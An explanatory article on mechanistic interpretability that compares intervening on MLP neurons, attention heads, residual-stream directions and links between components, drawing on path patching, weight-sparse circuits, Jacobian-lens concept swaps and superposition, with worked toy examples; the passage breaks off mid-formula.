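# Intervening on neurons or on the connections between components: what causal access to a neural network's internals can and cannot buy

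## Where inside a language model can one intervene?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It does this by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations, from the text and a fixed set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who runs the model themselves can read and change all of these numbers, either for one run or permanently. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, relies heavily on changing one thing inside the network and observing what happens to the output.

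Researchers can intervene at many places in a language model. Some change a single neuron, while others change the vectors that one component passes to the next. What either method can achieve depends on how information moves through a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models.

### One token through one layer

Take the prompt "The parents", which a model should continue with "are" and not with "is". The model first looks up a vector for each token. For "parents", call that vector r(0). A stack of layers then updates it, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

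r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The vector r is the residual stream, a running sum that every component takes its input from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative.

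The attention block usually comes first and contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, computes a vector from the residual stream at each of those positions, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is the head's contribution to the stream, and a(i) is the sum of the contributions of all heads in the layer. Heads move information from one token position to another, which the MLP block cannot do. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can change one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer.

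The MLP block then works on the updated sum, one position at a time. In the basic form given in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the block multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a wider hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Each entry of the hidden vector, after the nonlinearity, is the activation of one MLP neuron. The neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream. If a researcher raises its activation by δ, m(i) changes by δ times the vector of outgoing weights. Editing an MLP neuron therefore also edits the stream, along a single direction fixed by training.

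After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

A researcher can intervene on a single MLP neuron, the output of one attention head, the whole output m(i) of an MLP block, or the residual stream between two layers. A narrower method, path patching, changes only the link between one component that writes to the stream (the writer) and one that reads from it (the reader). Because the stream is a sum, part of what a head in layer 9 receives comes from, say, a particular head in layer 5, and a researcher can change that part for the layer 9 head while all other readers get the original. Elhage and colleagues show that each such link has its own "virtual weights", the product of the writer's output matrix and the reader's input matrix. Apart from the single neuron,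 all these places are interfaces, where one component's output becomes another's input.

An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and about as many neurons have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues infer that the components must communicate in superposition, meaning that the stream carries more features than it has dimensions and represents them in overlapping directions.

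### Which coordinates mean something

A vector has no single correct basis (set of axes), because rotating the axes and recomputing the coordinates loses no information. A basis is privileged when the architecture treats its coordinates individually, which makes features more likely to align with its axes.

The hidden layer of an MLP block has a privileged basis, which means that it matters which quantity sits on which axis. This is because the nonlinearity gives different results in different coordinates. For example, if the layer has two neurons and the nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero, the input (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). But if the input is rotated counterclockwise by 45 degrees before the nonlinearity and rotated back afterward, the result is (1, −1).

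The residual stream has no such step. Components read from it and write to it only through linear maps (setting aside a normalisation step that changes little here). If one rotates the stream by a matrix R and multiplies every reading matrix by the inverse of R, the two cancel, so the model behaves exactly as before even though every coordinate has changed. In theory, then, coordinate 512 of the stream is no more likely to mean something than a random direction.

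Trained models depart from this a little. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, followed up a report that some stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own model of 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. When they rotated the trained model at random and adjusted its weights to match, its loss barely changed, so the finished network does not depend on those axes. Models they trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the ordinary model and had no outliers in the stream. They ruled out normalisation as the cause, thought numerical precision unlikely, and provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not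 See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) supports this explanation on a simpler problem, fitting a matrix. A general rotation of the basis changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, but changed that of plain gradient descent only by rounding error.

A coordinate of the residual stream looks like a slightly better target for intervention than a random direction and a much worse one than a carefully chosen direction. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each coordinate in one model with the best-correlated coordinate in another, then did the same after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and the best rotation they could find did far better than either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*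 (2026) reports that across nine separately trained copies of the small model Pythia-70m, the rotation that maps one copy's stream onto another's looked like a random draw. A toy transformer with 104,000 parameters gave the same result. This seems to contradict the first paper, but the claim is made only "to first approximation", which leaves room for a difference of 0.02 in correlation. All of this evidence is correlational, and only an intervention can show what a coordinate does.

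This difference is easy to miss because papers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Arora and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it for the hidden units of an MLP block. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of causal work on language models, uses it for any coordinate of any activation vector, including the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks. De Varda and colleagues use it for coordinates of the residual stream. The choice of unit can affect results. In a test on subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted MLP neurons than when they counted coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. It is safer to use "MLP neuron" only for the hidden unit and "coordinate" for an entry of any other vector.

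### What one can do there

The simplest operation is addition. A researcher picks a vector v and a strength α and replaces the activation r with r + αv at some layer, usually to push the model towards a behaviour, which is called steering. Multiplying an activation by a factor, to strengthen or weaken it, serves the same purpose.

Ablation removes the contribution of a neuron or attention head by replacing its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. In activation patching, the researcher saves an activation from a run on one input, copies it into the same place during a run on another, and observes how the output changes.

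One can also remove a single direction from a vector. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the operation replaces r with r − (r·d)d, where r·d measures how far r extends along d. With r = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), r·d is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. Removing this one direction changes both coordinates.

All of these interventions last for one run unless the researcher repeats them on each run. Weight edits are permanent and apply to every later input. The usual approach, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is to retrain a chosen subset of weights on examples of the desired behaviour and freeze the others. The two kinds of intervention overlap, since setting an MLP neuron's outgoing weights to zero has exactly the same effect as ablating the neuron to zero on every run.

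### Measuring the effect

To say how much an intervention did, one needs a number m that summarises the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, in the 2024 version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the indirect effect of an internal variable z on an input x as

IE = m(x with z at its natural value) − m(x with z set to another value)

The input stays the same in both terms, so any difference comes from z.

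A common choice for m is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56. At that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", since e^3.56 is about 35.

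Suppose a researcher replaces one head's output with its value from a sentence about three other people, and the logit difference falls from 3.56 to 1.56 (the second number is invented). The head's indirect effect is 2, and the odds drop from 35 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The model still prefers "Mary", so looking only at the top answer would miss the effect. Wang and colleagues replaced what individual heads send directly to the output, one head at a time. Among heads in the late layers, three sharply lowered the logit difference when replaced and two raised it, so those two normally reduce the model's preference for the right name.

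The result of an intervention depends on the value that replaces the one the model computed. Using zero, an average, or a value from another sentence removes something different in each case, and the choice can change which components appear important.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Most behaviours involve more than one component. A circuit is a small set of the network's components, and the links between them, that is meant to account for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task with the two names.

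Faithfulness measures how well a circuit does on its own. The researcher ablates everything outside it and compares the result with the whole model. Arora and colleagues use the ratio

faithfulness = (m of the circuit alone − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

If the whole model scores 4, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.8. A companion measure, completeness, is computed by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. Its ideal value is 0, because a high score would mean that the network can do the task using components outside the circuit.

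The units of a circuit can be heads, neurons, or directions that a second network has learned. One such network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each direction will match one feature that a person can recognise. The reconstruction is never perfect, so a circuit made of SAE features either leaves out part of the activation or includes an error term that no one can interpret.

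### How the units compare

Mueller and colleagues compare units of intervention by how fine-grained they are, how many there are to search, whether all the relevant information must pass through them, and whether they are part of the model or come from something learned on top of it.

| Unit | Number to search | Must all information pass through it? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | One per layer | Yes, taken over all token positions | The model |
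| Attention head output | Layers × heads per layer (144 in GPT-2 small) | No | The model |
| MLP neuron | Layers × MLP width (typically 1.5 to 4 times the stream's width) | No | The model |
| Direction in the stream | Infinitely many | No | Usually learned from data |

Intervening on a small unit, such as a single neuron, lets a researcher change one behaviour without affecting others, at least when the unit has only one function. But many neurons respond to several unrelated features, so even a small edit to one neuron can disturb other behaviours. Mueller and colleagues therefore rate neurons as useful for locating a behaviour but less useful for explaining it.

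An exact search needs one run of the model for each candidate. This is easy for 144 heads, but testing every combination of them would take about 2 × 10^43 runs. To save time, researchers often estimate the indirect effect by multiplying the slope of m with respect to each activation by the difference between the activation's natural value and its replacement. One forward and one backward pass then cover every unit, though the estimate is inaccurate where the network's response is far from linear.

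Intervening at a place that all information must cross, which the survey calls a causal bottleneck, gives complete control over the output but reveals almost nothing about how the model produces it. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John and overwrites the whole residual stream after some layer, at every token position, with the stream from a different sentence. The output will be exactly the output for the other sentence. This happens at every layer, whatever that layer does, so the result doesn't show where the model chose the name. To learn more, the researcher has to replace less, such as a single position, component or direction.

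The model's own units are certainly part of its computation, but a learned direction may not be. The procedure that finds the direction may pick up something that correlates with the concept but doesn't affect the output, or construct something the model never represented. The result can also vary with the training set-up and random chance. However, directions can capture features that are spread over many coordinates, and according to the survey they are more precise for steering than single coordinates.

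### Three different aims

The best unit to intervene on depends on whether the researcher wants control, localisation or understanding. Control means changing the model's behaviour reliably and without side effects. Localisation means finding the components that a behaviour depends on. Understanding also requires working out what those components compute and what their activations represent.

Mueller and colleagues group localisation with editing, and treat explanation and the testing of a prior hypothesis as separate goals. Control and localisation also need separating, because the whole-stream swap achieves control without localising anything. Understanding what a component does takes more evidence than locating it. The patching experiment singled out three heads that favour the right name, but Wang and colleagues still had to find out what those heads do. They found that, on average, 59%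 of the heads' attention goes to the right name. When they fed name tokens through the heads' weights, the same name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These results are good evidence that the heads copy names, whereas the drop in the logit difference had shown only that they matter.

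## Why might the connections between components be the best place to intervene?

A component's internal workings affect the rest of the network only through its output. A researcher who could read and change these outputs might not need to understand every component in detail. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, published on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research) by the start of January 2023, argues that the connections between components are the most important places to study.

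### The argument from cooperating modules

The post begins with an analogy about working out what a set of unknown programs do. If each program came from altering machine code at random until it worked, understanding one would help little with the next. If all the programs were written in the same unfamiliar language, someone could learn that language and then read any of them. The post likens interpreting different networks to the first case and interpreting the connections between modules inside a network to the second, because modules that cooperate have to exchange messages in a consistent format.

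The post's example of why cooperation leads to a common language is a customer who supplies materials to an artist who makes sculptures. The customer has to tell the artist which sculpture to make, and the artist has to tell the customer which materials to supply. Both must interpret the same message in the same way every time. They can number the sculptures if only a few are possible, but if there are very many, it is easier to describe the parts, such as how many people the sculpture depicts and what expression each has. The messages then have a regular structure, and anyone who learns it can understand new messages. A commenter adds that a third module would find it easier to learn an existing format than to teach the others a new one.

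The post concludes that decoding a format should take less work than studying features one at a time, because it explains everything that the modules express in that format. It also concludes that changing a message should have few side effects if the channel exists to carry messages between two components. A single feature, by contrast, often accounts for only part of the effect that researchers ascribe to it, or has effects they didn't expect.

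Intervening on connections works only if the network contains modules, the modules use a stable format, and a changed message affects only the module meant to receive it. The post reports no experiments testing these conditions. It also predicts exceptions to the common format, because a network's learned heuristics probably each read the network's model of the world in their own way.

### Do trained networks contain modules?

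A module is a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else, and that together do one specialised job. Attention heads and MLP blocks are separate parts by design, but they aren't necessarily modules, because many heads may share a job and one head may do several.

A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of the database MySQL doubted that working systems need modules. He pointed to a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every query. Another commenter replied that the function's comments divide it into five phases, and that each condition uses only a few of the variables. The two disagreed partly about what counts as modular, so any test of modularity in neural networks needs a measurable definition.

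Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used only the weights to measure how well a network separates into groups of neurons. They had an algorithm divide the neurons into 12 groups. For each group, they divided the total strength of the connections leaving it by the summed connection strength of all its neurons, then added up the 12 fractions. A low total means the groups are well separated. Uneven weights can produce some grouping by chance, so they compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer.

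The results varied with the architecture and the training method. Large image classifiers trained on ImageNet had better-separated groups than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. The groups in a mid-sized classifier trained on smaller images usually weren't clearly better separated than those in its shuffled copies, unless training combined dropout (switching neurons off at random) with pruning (removing weak weights). Filan and colleagues also tried a task that seemed to call for modules, in which a network adds the class numbers of two images shown side by side. Relative to their shuffled copies, networks trained on this task had better-separated groups than networks trained on pairs from the same class.

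This only weakly supports the post. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study that used the same kind of measure, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". All of these networks were either small or image classifiers, and neurons with strong connections to each other don't necessarily share a function.

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from training that favours small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one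 concept over many coordinates.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on the training data. When they ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed.

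The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the position where the string has to end. The task uses 9 of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network. This closely matches the post's picture of a few specialised parts passing signals that a person can interpret.

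Other circuits were harder to separate from the rest of the network. To decide whether a list in the code is nested, one model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and its minor parts add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without task-specific data.

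Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, unlike those in dense models. Training for sparsity can therefore produce something like modules, but this isn't evidence that ordinary training does.

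Researchers may be able to use a sparse model's readable format to intervene on a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. The same procedure worked less well on a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

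### Is there a shared format?

Components could share a format without forming modules. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before it can determine which will be useful. Many names can lead to "basketball", and many later computations may need it, so it is efficient for all of them to use one consistent direction for the concept.

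The paper under discussion tests this by intervention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the Claude models made by their company, Anthropic. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the stream vector h at position t affects the final vector at that position and all later ones, then took the average over positions and 1,000 texts:

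J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t

J is a matrix of slopes, known as a Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name. Multiplying the model's output matrix by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A small push along the direction for "France" raises that token's score, on average over many contexts. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

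To replace one concept with another, researchers measure the residual stream's coordinates along the two concepts' directions, swap them, and leave everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. In a made-up example, coordinates of 3 for "France" and 0.5 for "China" would become 0.5 and 3.

If there is a shared format, the same swap should work in any task that uses the concept. In one example, swapping France for China made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer three prompts about France with China's capital, language and continent. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with 16 kinds of prompt and 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept had been only weakly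 present along its direction. Perhaps the model handles small numbers somewhere else, or directions for single tokens don't capture how it represents them.

Swaps also worked on concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, but swapping spider for ant changes the answer to 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

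Any direction that correlates with the concept might produce these successes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second set of concept directions without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. This is good evidence that the model's later steps use the concept mainly through the J-space.

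Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" in its residual stream with that for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was nearly the same across eight passages. The residual stream must therefore also hold information about the language in another form, and the model must use that form to continue the text.

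Removing the J-space had similarly selective effects. The researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to almost zero, while scores for classifying sentiment and extracting answers from a text hardly changed. The researchers say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules.

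Gurnee and colleagues also found signs of a shared format in the weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies the lens directions about ten times as much as random directions. This is weaker evidence than the swaps. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the lens favours directions along which a small disturbance grows strongly and coherently as it passes through the model. If so, the amplification partly results from how the lens picks its directions.

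In at least one case, the part of the stream outside the J-space accounted for the whole effect of a swap. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task scored by how often a model accepts. Without intervention, the model accepted 46.7% of the time. Swapping the J-space part of the stream, with anywhere from 5 to 200 lens directions, left the rate between 45% and 46.7%. Swapping only the rest reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole vector.

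Nanda replicated the core results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and accepts that models have a common store for intermediate results. He expects the lens to miss some of what is in it, because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. He points out that if a circuit receives a concept from only one other circuit, the pair may not use the shared direction. A common format is therefore likely for information that many components read, but less likely for information passed between only two.

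### Editing one output or one link

The post's claim about side effects assumes a channel that connects only two components. But every later component reads from the residual stream, so changing one component's output changes the input to all of them.

Take a component A that writes the number 2. Reader B passes on 1 times what it receives from A, reader C passes on −0.5 times what it receives, and the output is the sum of what B and C pass on. (In a transformer, A's own contribution would also reach the output directly, which the example leaves out.)

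| Intervention | B passes on | C passes on | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
| Ablate A to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cut only the link from A to B | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Cut only the link from A to C | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

A raises the output by 2 through B and lowers it by 1 through C, but ablating A shows only the net effect, an increase of 1. If C passed on −1 times its input, the two effects would cancel, and a researcher who only ablated A would wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

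To change only one link, a researcher can use path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of the sentences about Mary and John. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original input and save what A writes.
2. Run it on another input and save what A writes there. (To cut the link, as in the table, use zero instead.)
3. Run the original input again. When the chosen reader is about to compute, replace its input x with x − A(original) + A(other).
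4. Give all other readers the stream as it was, and measure how the output changes.

An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. A researcher can patch any of the three alone.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single links to complete routes through a network. With two layers f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream, the output is

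f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output. We can test whether f₁ depends on what f₀ writes by replacing x with another input only in the f₀(x) inside the brackets. Each additional block doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, so it has 2^24 routes, or nearly 17 million, even before we separate heads or token positions.

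They tested the method on a common explanation of how models repeat text. If "Nathan" has appeared once and "N" appears again, the model predicts "athan". On this explanation, a head in an early layer records the previous token at each position. A later head, called an induction head, finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. The induction head would need only three routes: the current token directly to its query, the early head's record to its key, and the token to be copied directly to its value.

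In a model with two layers of attention and no MLP blocks, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept these routes and fed an unrelated text into every other route to the two induction heads. The explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the heads' effect, on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming the heads don't matter and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example. The score rose to 48.6% when they added more routes, mostly ones in which first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position. The same information reaches the induction heads both directly and through other heads, so cutting one link doesn't block it.

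### What holds for the stream and what holds for a link

The claim about effort fits the residual stream best. Once a researcher has the direction for "France", it helps explain every computation that reads it. But because many computations read the same direction, the claim about side effects mostly fails there. The swap to China changed the capital, the language and the continent together, which suits replacing the country entirely but not correcting a single fact about it. Some processing is unaffected by such an edit, as the passage that continued in Spanish shows. On the other hand, superposition means that editing one feature can disturb unrelated features.

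Editing a single link leaves the other components that read from A unaffected, at least until the chosen reader writes its changed output to the residual stream. But it saves little work, because the two components may use a direction that no others share, and there are many links to examine. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one can read from the other. Each reading head has three inputs (query, key and value), which makes 28,512 links, not counting MLP blocks.

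Such an edit is also difficult to make permanent. A link has only virtual weights, so a permanent edit would have to change the writer's output matrix or the reader's input matrix. Changing the output matrix generally affects the writer's other readers, and changing the input matrix generally affects what the reader receives from other writers. Researchers therefore usually have to repeat the most precise edit to a connection on every run.

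## What do superposition and distributed representations do to an edit?

An edit to one feature can disturb unrelated ones, and how much it does depends on how the model arranges its features across the coordinates of a vector. Neurons can be polysemantic, representations can be distributed, and features can be in superposition. Each of these conditions affects an edit differently, though researchers often conflate them.

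### Polysemantic, distributed or superposed

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes polysemanticity, distributed representations and superposition. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons doesn't count because these are related in meaning, though the dividing line is subjective. A feature has a distributed representation if its direction combines several coordinates instead of lying along one. A researcher can demonstrate polysemanticity by studying one neuron, and a distributed representation by studying one feature. Superposition is a property of the whole set of features, so demonstrating it conclusively requires finding more features than dimensions.

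Polysemantic neurons and distributed representations can both occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows this with two features and two neurons. If the features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Each neuron then responds to both features and each feature is spread across both neurons, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

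If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero in the rotated version, later components receive the same vector, (0, 0.707), whichever of the two features is present on its own. Projecting out the first feature's direction instead removes that feature and leaves the second unchanged. A distributed representation therefore interferes with edits to single coordinates, but not with an edit along the right direction.

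We would expect features in the residual stream to be spread over the coordinates in this way, because it has no privileged basis. The hidden layer of an MLP block has one, so Gurnee and colleagues find it more surprising that features there don't line up with neurons. This mismatch may have causes other than a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small models with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights sometimes caused several features to share a neuron, and training methods that favour sparse activity kept them there.

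Superposition can also occur without distributed representations. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each of which responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer represents 200 features, each using a single neuron. Later layers can still tell a neuron's two features apart if the residual stream already records whether the text is code or a novel. Ablating one of these neurons would remove both of its features, but a researcher who tested the edit only on Python code would miss the damage to romance novels.

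### Why would a network accept the interference?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that networks learn superposition. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features f into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

h = Wf, reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, b is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. One experiment used a network with two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

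Shi and colleagues explain the effect of sparsity with an even smaller case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, have to share one dimension. The network stores f₁ − f₂, so a positive result means feature 1 is present and a negative one means feature 2 is. This fails only when both are present, because the difference is then 0 and both seem absent. The expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead stored feature 1 perfectly and always guessed 0 for feature 2, the error would be p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.05 its error is 0.005 rather than 0.05. Sharing works only because the readout is nonlinear. The best linear readout captures just half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

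Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference, alternating and simultaneous. In alternating interference, feature A is present and B is not, and the network has to ignore a weak false signal for B, which is easy with a threshold. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to recover the strength of A even though B adds to it or subtracts from it. This is much harder, but if features are independent and each is present with probability p, it happens with a probability proportional to p², while the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p. For rare features, the benefit therefore outweighs the interference. Phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" are ideal for superposition because they can't both occur at the same place in a text.

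An edit such as steering can upset this arrangement by activating a feature in a text that doesn't contain it, alongside the features the text does contain. That combination may never have occurred in training, so the model may not have learned to keep those features apart.

### Three features in two dimensions

The side effects are easiest to calculate for three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

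w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Any two of these have a dot product of −0.5. A later component could read feature i as ReLU(r·wᵢ), where r is the activation vector. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then r = (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. Shi and colleagues point out that this works for any one feature at any strength, but that all three at equal strength add up to (0, 0), the same vector as no features. With two features active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5.

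The table gives the readings of features 1, 2 and 3, in that order, after three different edits.

| Edit | Only feature 1 active | Only feature 2 active | Only feature 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Set coordinate 1 to zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| Set coordinate 2 to zero | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Project out w₂ | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

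Suppose a researcher wants to remove feature 2 but can edit only single coordinates. They might delete coordinate 2, where the feature has its largest entry, 0.866. Features 2 and 3 would then each survive at a quarter of their strength and would be indistinguishable downstream. Projecting out w₂ instead removes feature 2 completely and keeps features 1 and 3 distinguishable, though each loses a quarter of its strength.

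Deleting coordinate 1 works as well on feature 1 as the projection does on feature 2, but only because w₁ happens to lie on that axis. The advantage of directions is that every feature has one, whereas two axes can line up with at most two of the three features. The loss of a quarter comes from the overlap. Projecting out a direction w of length 1 changes the reading of feature j, before the ReLU, by

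−(r·w)(w·wⱼ)

With only feature 1 active and w = w₂, this is −(−0.5)(−0.5), or −0.25.

Steering along the same direction has different side effects. Adding αw₂ when feature 1 is active gives feature 1 a reading of 1 − 0.5α and feature 2 a reading of α − 0.5. At α = 1 both read 0.5, and at α = 2 feature 1 reads 0 and feature 2 reads 1.5. Subtracting w₂ to suppress feature 2 can be worse. If no feature is active, the subtraction makes features 1 and 3 each read 0.5, although neither is in the text. Projection avoids this because it leaves a zero vector unchanged.

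A more careful edit first reads feature 2 through the ReLU and then subtracts only that much of w₂. This removes feature 2 entirely when it is active alone, and changes nothing when only feature 1 is active, because the reading is then 0. Ablating one feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the same way, since the SAE applies a threshold before it assigns the feature a value. But the edit isn't exact when features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both active, it leaves feature 1 at 0.75 instead of 1.

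### From two dimensions to thousands

Overlaps are much smaller in a real residual stream. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√n in size, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for n = 4,096. Training can't improve much on this if the features greatly outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit, known as the Welch bound, for F directions of length 1. At least one pair must overlap by

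√((F − n) / (n(F − 1)))

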